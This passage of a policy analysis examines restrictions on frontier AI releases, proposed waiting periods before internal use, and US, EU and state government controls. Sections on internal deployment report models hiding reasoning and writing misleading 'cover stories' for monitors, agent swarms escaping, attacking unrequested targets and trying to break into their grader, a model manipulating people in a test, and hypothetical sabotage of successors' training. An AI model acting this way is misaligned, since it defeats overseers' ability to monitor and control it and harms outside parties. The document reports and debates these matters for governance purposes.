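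The low repair rate also supports temporary restriction. If Anthropic had opened the unfiltered model to everyone in late May, attackers could have run the same searches and found many of the same flaws before maintainers repaired them. The Stimson Center grants that temporary restriction "may have been the right choice for Mythos" because it was the first model of its kind. But it objects to making restriction a lasting policy, partly because less well-meaning companies could use Anthropic's example to justify controlling what people may ask and what answers they get. It disagrees with Anthropic less about the decision to restrict Mythos in April 2026 than about how long restriction should last and what should happen in the meantime.

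Wide access would help overworked maintainers most as vetted access combined with paid help. A volunteer with hundreds of unread reports gains little from a model that produces more, unless it can also check reports and draft repairs.

Open weights may be more useful for protecting ordinary devices. Stout (2026) argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that a $200-a-month subscription to a frontier model cannot protect billions of phones and computers. Free models that run on the device could detect fraudulent messages and review records of suspicious activity much more cheaply. Many of these tasks probably don't require a model as strong as Mythos, so developers could use less dangerous open models for them.

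### Whether capabilities spread anyway

If other developers will soon offer the same capability, restricting one model mainly affects people who obey the rules. Krikorian cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview completed it in three. Chinese companies released two capable open-weight models around the time of the June shutdown. Stout reports that in July another, Moonshot's Kimi K3, roughly matched the best public models of early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones, while the Stimson Center quotes an estimate of six to nine months.

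Tech Policy Press uses this point to answer the objection that nobody can recall open weights. It argues that a developer can withdraw access only from its own customers, and the attackers Amodei fears were never among them. They can use another company's open model, which Anthropic cannot switch off. This argument holds once an equally capable open model exists. Until then, attackers who want the strongest capability have to become customers under a false identity, take over a customer's account or steal the weights, and the developer has a chance to stop each of these. Publishing the weights permanently removes that chance, even if competitors would have needed another year to catch up.

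How fast the capability spreads also depends partly on what developers release, because outsiders can't distil a model on an industrial scale unless they can send it requests. Stout reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on that scale. Anthropic had earlier accused three Chinese labs, including Moonshot, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If Kratsios is right, public access to Fable helped produce the open model that critics now cite as proof that restriction is futile.

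Stout instead concludes from the same allegation that developers should guard their hosted services better, since they can see new accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator can. He argues that banning open models would protect developers from competition and reduce their reason to fix their own security. Amodei also opposes such a ban, arguing that the people who would misuse the models are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

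Companies may also stop publishing strong models. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, possibly by barring public release. Beijing later announced draft export controls. If China restricts its best models too, open models may fall further behind, although criminals could still use the ones already published.

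The spread of capabilities gives a developer good reason to review its restrictions whenever a competitor releases an equal model, because withholding then protects few people and public hosted access adds little risk. That spread is a poor reason to be the first to publish a dangerous capability, since the developer's own decision would then cause it. Krikorian accepts that restriction can delay the spread of a capability and that this "is worth something", but he does not regard the delay itself as safety.

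### A research commons and tiered access

Konwinski argues for a research commons and against "openness at all costs". The commons would bring together scientists from many institutions and give them frontier-scale computing power and access to the strongest models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He doesn't expect its budget to match those of the largest labs, since training one frontier model costs billions of dollars, but he hopes that having less money will push its members towards methods the labs overlook. Through the commons, scientists could look for faults in the strongest models without working for the companies that sell them.

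The commons would still need rules about whom to admit, so it would move some decisions about access to a new body rather than end them. It might also depend on the companies it is meant to check. The political scientist Allison Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, raises this objection to putting universities in charge of AI governance. She argues that leading universities increasingly rely on the labs for computing power and research credits. A commons that needs the labs' permission to study their models would have the same weakness unless a law or binding contract guaranteed its access.

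Stanger would require people to prove who and where they are before using the most dangerous capabilities, much as drivers need a licence, and would keep everything else open to all. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a similar approach to open weights, combining tiered release with investment in safeguards and in society's preparedness. Tiers would let Gladstein's dissident keep a private model for planning a protest, while requiring a laboratory to identify itself before asking about dangerous viruses. Tiers work less well when one model has both kinds of skill, because a developer cannot publish the weights for one skill without the other. Filters like Fable's can separate the skills only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Amodei mentions research on training models in separable modules, which might eventually let a developer publish a model without its dangerous parts.

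Stanger thinks withholding Mythos Preview may well have been the responsible choice, but she objects that a single private firm made it without public deliberation. Neither she nor Konwinski sets a limit on how long a developer may use a model internally before outsiders receive it. If members of a commons got each model only on its release date, the developer's staff could already be using the next one.

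## The case against using internally what is too dangerous to release

A developer that withholds a model usually keeps using it, and its staff may use it to build the next one. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) objects to this in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* and proposes barring developers from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Konwinski and the other critics of restriction mostly want wider access for the sake of people who lack it, while Patel also wants it as a way to restrain developers.

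### Patel's argument

Patel considers recursive self-improvement the most dangerous use of a model. A stranger who jailbreaks a model can do only as much damage as that model makes possible. A model that helps build its successor could do more, for example by tampering with the training data or leaving holes in the closed test environments so that the next model can escape. The next model will have all the dangerous skills of the current one and some new ones. Patel says that a company that considers a model too dangerous to release but lets it do this work is like someone who considers a pit bull too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home with a baby.

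The argument also depends on Patel's claim that the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before it lets the model build a successor. If so, every unsolved problem that blocks release also blocks building a successor, and a company can't consistently call a model unfit for the public but fit for that work. A model could, however, pass every test for release and still be unfit to build its successor.

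Patel would let companies take the time they need to build classifiers and monitoring before they release a model. They could even block the public version from doing frontier machine-learning research, so that foreign competitors couldn't use it to speed up their own work during the 90 days. In his example, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable were also open to the public. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so under this rule its staff could not have used the underlying model for such research until 7 September. The rule would have a larger effect now, because Anthropic could not use any of the models it is holding back to build their successors while its pause on general release lasts.

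Patel expects that without such a rule, developers will release less and less of what they have. Release takes work that internal research doesn't need, such as building filters, arranging secure hosting with cloud companies and training the model to make slides or animated videos. Releasing a model that replaces office workers may also provoke the public and the government, whereas using it only for the company's own research would not. Income from customers also matters less to a company that expects to earn far more by being first to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work.

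In a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), Patel supports this with a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. The firm also estimates that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing power goes to training, experiments and the company's own use of Claude. These figures come from an investor, and they indicate how much of its resources Anthropic uses itself, not how far its private models are ahead of its public ones, since staff may be using the public models for much of that work.

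### Waiting with and without release

Patel offers his rule as an amendment to one that Amodei published two days earlier. Amodei describes the use of AI in AI research as a spectrum, from long-established uses, such as writing code that filters training data, to models building their successors without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks the latter may soon be possible and that no company should do it. He suggests drawing a line between these extremes with a waiting period, during which companies may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could lengthen it substantially.

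Anthropic's own 14-day trial is much shorter. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors, and adds that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic could complete either wait before any member of the public had used the model.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a third design, which covers more of what happens inside a company. The developer would send an auditor a hash of the model's weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The hash identifies the exact weights, so the developer couldn't test one version and deploy another. The rule would apply to any internal use, including ordinary office work, although the auditor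 could allow early use in an emergency.

| Proposal | Length of wait | When it starts | What it blocks meanwhile | Public release required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | At least 90 days | Public release | Building a successor | Yes |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | End of training | Improving future models | No |
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | End of training | Improving future models | No |
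| annawang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | Filing of the hash | All internal use except safety testing | No |

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time the waits without release would gain, using a computer model built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay to pretraining would gain only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

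Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same computer model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The gains are modest because researchers keep working during a wait with the best AI model that has already completed its own, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. The two analyses share a computer model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

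In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two" for safety research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) concludes that Anthropic should stop instead. He assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before a point of no return and that nobody makes progress during the waits. Even on these generous assumptions, six waits of 14 days gain only 84 days, well short of what Amodei had hoped for. Häggström also objects that Amodei would adopt the longer wait only if competitors had to do the same.

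Patel's 90 days would probably cause more delay than Amodei's 90, because the count starts later. A company that needed 60 days after training to prepare a public release would have to wait 150 days after training before using the model to build a successor. For this reason, Patel thinks the slow work of preparing a release is good for humanity. But a company that learned to release faster would shorten its wait.

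### How large the gap is

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that the companies can safely release their most powerful models, according to the people Mills interviewed for Axios in November. Their fear is partly about control, since researchers running internal tests found the models difficult or even impossible to contain, the sources said. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted the companies to end public release and also stop training new models.

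The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no measure of how far ahead the private models are. The models' proofs are better evidence that the gap is real, because anyone with the training can check them. An unreleased Claude produced the Riemann proof, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of problems. But skill in mathematics doesn't show that a model is hard to control, and the public has only the sources' claims as evidence of that.

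A gap in months doesn't show how much more capable a private model is unless the speed of progress is also known. Suppose a company's best private model is six months ahead of its best public one. If capability doubles every *d* months, the private model is ahead by a factor of 2^(6/*d*). That factor is 2 if capability doubles every six months and 4 if it doubles every three. If the gap also widened to nine months, as Patel's account of the incentives suggests it might, the factor would be 8.

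Measured rates of progress fall in roughly this range. The evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about seven months in METR's original estimate and about 3.5 months for more recent models. A six-month gap would mean tasks 1.8 times as long at the older rate and 3.3 times as long at the newer one. Danger doesn't necessarily increase in proportion to task length, and a model may cross an important threshold, such as breaking into a well-defended network, all at once.

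METR has also studied how fast Anthropic is improving its models. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

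The estimate comes largely from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

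METR's finding is about the speed of progress, so it can't confirm how far ahead Anthropic's private models are. It does affect how much a given time gap matters. If a six-month gap used to amount to a factor of 2, it would amount to about 2.5 at 1.3 times the speed, 4 at twice the speed, and 8 at three times the speed. A company could therefore keep its release schedule unchanged and still leave the public further behind.

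Outsiders can do little to check these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust METR's reading of data that it says is open to several interpretations.

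An earlier document, Anthropic's August risk report, shows how much can depend on access to the full version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

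Public release would solve only part of this problem. Users could judge for themselves how capable a model is, and legislators would not have to rely on rumours about it, but neither group could see how much the model speeds up research inside the company.

### Harm from unreleased models

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper by Charlotte Stix and co-authors, describes how internal deployment could concentrate power and lead a company to lose control of its own systems. The company hands more and more of its research to AI because each improvement speeds up the next. If one of those systems has goals that its makers did not intend, it is already close to the code, the computing power and the training of its successors, and few people outside the company know that it exists. Oversight that begins when a company releases a product comes too late to catch this.

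In the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models attacked outside companies, including Hugging Face. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, date the first escapes within OpenAI to May. Large waves of activity on the internet followed in June, and attacks on other companies in July. OpenAI disclosed the problem only at the end of July, and in August a METR investigation revealed that it was much worse than OpenAI's first statements had implied. Yudkowsky and his co-authors campaign against building superhuman AI, so they have a reason to emphasise the incident, but Amodei, who wants to keep building it, describes much the same behaviour.

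In Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group. The agents also tried to break into the "grader", the system that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same tendencies might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

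The incident shows that a model can harm the public before its release. It gives less support to Patel's remedy. He would restrict the use of a finished model to build its successor, whereas these agents were working on scored tasks. If that work was part of their own training or testing, a 90-day rule would not have applied to it. The design by annawang has a similar gap, since it lets developers keep training a model and testing its safety during the wait. Yudkowsky and his co-authors also mention an Anthropic model that manipulated people during a cybersecurity test in July, and a rule about successors would not have prevented that either. Secure test environments and close monitoring would have been more relevant in both cases.

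Public release might have helped indirectly, if users had noticed similar behaviour in an earlier model and reported it. That is hard to judge, because few customers run large swarms of agents for weeks on difficult scored tasks, and the behaviour may appear only under those conditions.

### Are the problems of release really a subset?

A company may withhold a model because strangers would misuse it or because the model itself misbehaves. These are different risks, but Patel's subset premise treats all obstacles to release as one kind of problem. A model that does exactly what its user asks and never deceives anyone would be very dangerous in public if it could design a virus, because some users would ask for one. The same model might be a fairly safe research assistant for a hundred engineers who want no such thing. Resistance to jailbreaks is essential in public but matters much less among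 those engineers, so at least one problem of release lies outside the set Patel describes.

A company also has more control over its staff than over the public. It can check their backgrounds, limit what each of them may do, record everything, and dismiss or report anyone who breaks the rules. A public service has to answer millions of strangers within seconds and can't block too many harmless requests without driving customers away. An internal monitor can be slow and expensive, and it can raise many false alarms for people to examine. Safeguards that are too crude for a public service might therefore be good enough inside the company.

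Vetting has limits. An employee can be a spy, a thief can take over an employee's account, and a company's leaders may want to misuse the model themselves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe this last danger of exclusive access. Misuse is less likely inside a company than outside it, but someone who misuses a model from inside could have much greater access to its weights and to computing power.

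Patel answers that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping a user to make a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to catch a swarm of agents secretly corrupting the next model's training data. The user's request at least has a recognisable subject, whereas sabotage may look like ordinary research code, and the model has reason to hide it. His argument is strong where the company uses the same method to catch both, such as reading a model's written reasoning. The "cover story" reasoning in Mills's report would defeat that method whether the model was released or used only internally.

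The reply is weaker for classifiers that only look for dangerous topics. A filter may miss a cleverly worded question about viruses, but that is little evidence of whether a different system, designed to inspect changes to training code, would notice sabotage, since a company might be good at one of these jobs and bad at the other.

So the premise holds only for some reasons for withholding a model. The unrepaired software that worried Anthropic in April was a good reason to keep Mythos Preview from attackers, but it was not evidence of whether the model would sabotage AI research. Mills's sources describe models that researchers can't reliably contain. If a company withholds a model for that reason, Patel's comparison with the pit bull fits well, because vetting the staff doesn't make the model more trustworthy.

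Anthropic accepts part of this. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Its conduct partly matches this, since it has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model as well as pausing general release. But Anthropic decides for itself when a model is safe enough for its researchers, with outside evaluators watching inside the company, while Patel would require it to first trust the model enough to let the public use it.

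AdamYedidia, who found Patel's essay very convincing overall, doubts that 90 trouble-free days in public would provide much evidence that a model is safe for recursive self-improvement. Patel's exceptions add to this doubt, because if the public version refuses to do frontier machine-learning research, nobody outside the company will see how the model behaves while doing it. The public would test Fable, and the company would then use Mythos for the one kind of work the test left out. A model that deceives its monitors might also behave well in public for 90 days. Public use is much better at exposing jailbreaks and odd behaviour in everyday tasks.

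### What forced release could cost

Patel's rule would give developers a new reason to release too early. A company in a close race wants to use its newest model to develop the next one as soon as possible, and every week spent improving the safeguards would delay that. At present, a cautious company can keep a model from the public for months without slowing its own research. Patel would remove that option in order to slow the research, but some companies would respond by hurrying the release. Amodei's version doesn't create this pressure, because his waiting period ends on the same day whether or not the company releases anything. Patel's rule would be safer if someone other than the developer had to approve the safeguards before the 90 days could begin.

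Patel's rule would still allow defenders a head start like the one in Project Glasswing, but the developer's own researchers would have to wait too, so each extra week would hold back the developer's work. In biology, where a defence may take years to develop, 90 days of public access to a badly filtered model could do far more damage than 90 days of careful internal use.

Release also helps competitors, including those the rule would not cover. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and less to steal. Forced release would counteract part of that effect by letting a Chinese company train on a new model's outputs during the 90 days in which its American maker had to wait to use it for research. If public models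 refused to do machine-learning research, as Patel suggests, competitors could not use them directly as researchers unless someone found a jailbreak. But competitors could still train their own models to imitate the public models' skill in programming or mathematics, which is useful in AI research.

The same refusal would also hinder outsiders whom nobody wants to slow down, such as university scientists who study AI safety. They also do machine-learning research, and a filter may not reliably distinguish their work from an attempt to build a stronger model. The public version would be least useful to them in their own field. Vetted access could help, but a company or a government would again be choosing the users.

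Lawmakers would also have to define public release. A company could meet a loosely written rule by charging a very high price for a model, limiting each customer to a few requests a day or blocking most scientific subjects. Mills reports that some people foresee frontier models staying inside the companies, with outsiders using them only through products for particular fields. If such products counted as release, the 90 days would begin even though few people could test the model freely. But if they didn't count, a company with a sound safety reason for narrow access could not use the model to build a successor at all.

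"Successor" needs a definition too. Developers produce many intermediate versions of a model, so a company could make a series of small improvements and claim that none was a new model. To prevent this, the design by annawang covers a whole family of models as soon as any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, with a penalty for developers who wrongly claim an exemption. Patel's rule would need a similar provision, and someone with access to the unreleased versions would have to make the comparison.

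## The case for letting governments decide

Patel's rule and Amodei's waiting period would need a public authority to enforce them. Supporters of government control want such an authority to decide on releases too. The people who would suffer most from an attack on a power grid or a bank never agreed to rely on Anthropic's judgement, and they can vote out a government but not a company's board.

### Goodwill and the force of law

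*The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an April article in the American online law and security journal Just Security, applies this reasoning to Mythos Preview. Anthropic decided alone to withhold the model. No regulator could have ordered it to do so, and no government could have stopped it from releasing the model to everyone. The article considers Anthropic's choice reasonable but objects that the public had to depend on a company's goodwill. The next developer with such a model might release it quickly or publish its weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with a model in January 2025.

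Governments can also know things that a developer doesn't. Intelligence agencies track hostile hackers, and a public testing body can compare unreleased models from competing companies. The US has such a body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to a May announcement by NIST (2026). CAISI's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings. A developer may still know its own model best, but it doesn't have comparable access to its competitors' models.

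A proposal in Just Security would give regulators the power to pause a deployment. The regulator would test each new model before it became widely available, and the developer would have to keep it off the market if the regulator found an unacceptable risk. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, or a new agency could hold this power. The threshold would be an amount of foreseeable harm, like the one in California's SB 53, which the proposal gives as 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

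A threshold of harm suits the purpose better than a threshold of computing power, because a model trained with little computing power can be dangerous and one trained with a lot can be harmless. But a threshold of harm is much harder to apply. A regulator can test whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but it then has to estimate, before the public has used the model, how many attackers would get past the filters, what they would attack and how much damage they would do. Two competent regulators could easily disagree about whether the same model crosses the threshold.

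California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047. Critics objected to its computing thresholds and to a mandatory "kill switch", which they expected to discourage open-source developers. The Just Security proposal aims to avoid both objections by using a threshold of harm and having the regulator act before release.

This timing also means the power would have had no effect on Mythos Preview in April, because Anthropic did not want to release it widely, and would not cover the internal use that worries Patel. Just Security also suggests licensing very large training runs. That would involve the government much earlier, but officials would have to judge a model that did not yet exist.

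### What the June order says

The US government had no such power in 2026, so it began with persuasion. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that White House officials met Amodei on 17 April, while the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos. Later that month the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving the model to about 70 more companies, which would have brought the total to about 120.

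The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing down the government's own use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American ones, was already using the model. On 2 June Anthropic nevertheless added about 150 organisations, twice as many as the White House had opposed in April.

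President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the same day. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. Lobbying had reportedly cut the order's review period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

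Law firms describe the order differently. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) emphasises that the order encourages developers to give the government early access but does not require them to. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form "with mandatory implications", and points to the classified tests and the review period that the government will manage.

The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives some support to both. Section 3(a) directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking skills and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, but the order attaches no duties to the label.

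Under section 3(b), a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The public gets access some time after those partners, so its wait could be much longer than 30 days. Many news reports, including PBS's, wrongly describe the period as 30 days before public release.

Section 3(c) states that "nothing in this section" authorises compulsory licensing. This means only that the section creates no such power, though Axios' *Scoop* reads it as a bar on compulsory licensing. Section 5(a) preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Under section 5(c), the order gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government, so a developer that thought the NSA had treated it unfairly could not sue on the basis of the order.

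### The export-control directive

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers. Three days after the release of Fable 5, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau uses these letters to require a single company to get a licence before exporting a particular item. The requirement applies immediately and without public consultation. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

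This letter required a licence before any foreign person, including those in the US and Anthropic's foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second fits poorly because the letter covered every foreign person, including those from allied countries.

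The letter also assumed that people who send a question to a model on an American server are receiving an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters thought existing law did not cover remote access.

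Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sees only a weak defence in the argument that giving users access to a model amounts to handing over the technology because they can copy its abilities through distillation. It notes that engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the US as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic to Commerce. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, he suggests that a dangerous answer from the model might itself count as controlled technology. Even then, he thinks the justification for a ban on all foreign access depends on whether Anthropic's filters worked.

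The two sides described the jailbreak differently. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that provided a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws.

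Anthropic later examined the report by Amazon researchers that led to the directive. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. The report contained one working attack, and every model Anthropic tested could write it, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But the government's account doesn't settle the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic, however, says that CAISI tested both the original and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see what evaluation supported such a broad directive.

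On 26 June, Commerce dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees. Everyone else still needed a licence, and the restrictions on Fable 5 remained, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more ordinary programming work. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, computing power for testing, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. The directive therefore changed Anthropic's conduct quickly. The promises may be more valuable than the classifier, since, according to Anthropic, the blocked technique gave attackers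 nothing new.

### A request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked but did not order OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

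The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to release it in stages, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI objects in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

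A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies decide for themselves when and how widely to release a model. The statement is consistent with the June order, but it omits the pressure on companies to agree. OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department force Anthropic's strongest models off the market.

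A week later, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That description is fair, although the order itself creates no licence.

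### The December request on cryptography

The most recent intervention concerned research rather than a model's release. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the NSA also wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it.

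On 5 December the companies published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

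Goldwasser's argument is strong because replacing a weak code takes time, and defenders can't begin until somebody finds the weakness. The NSA has a good reason to keep a dangerous finding private while defenders replace the code. But it also breaks foreign codes, so it might benefit from a weakness that everyone else would want fixed. An agency that only protected codes would be easier to trust with the decision.

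### Powers in published law

The rules in the EU, California and New York are public. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient or if there may be a serious risk across the EU. For that evaluation, the Commission can request access to the model, including its source code.

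Article 93 lets the Commission stop a release, which neither of the other two articles does. The Commission can request that a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 lets it fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use these powers from August 2026.

Just Security points out that the Act requires developers to reduce serious risks but doesn't specify by how much, by what means or how to measure the reduction. A developer therefore first judges what is acceptable, and the Commission has to show afterwards that the judgement was wrong. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the EU market, which leaves out much of what happens inside a company.

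California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Both require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do. Neither lets a regulator halt a release or require particular safeguards, so SB 53's threshold of harm determines only what a company must report. Such a law could have given officials more information about Mythos Preview, but no say in who received it.

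| Measure | Status | Can it stop a release? | Can it stop internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed June 2026 | No | No |
| Export-control directive | In force 12–30 June 2026 | Yes, by requiring a licence for foreign users | Only by foreign staff |
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers from August 2026 | Yes, within the EU | Generally not before the model reaches the EU market |
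| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect January 2027 | No | No |
| Just Security's pause power | Proposed | Yes, before wide release | No |

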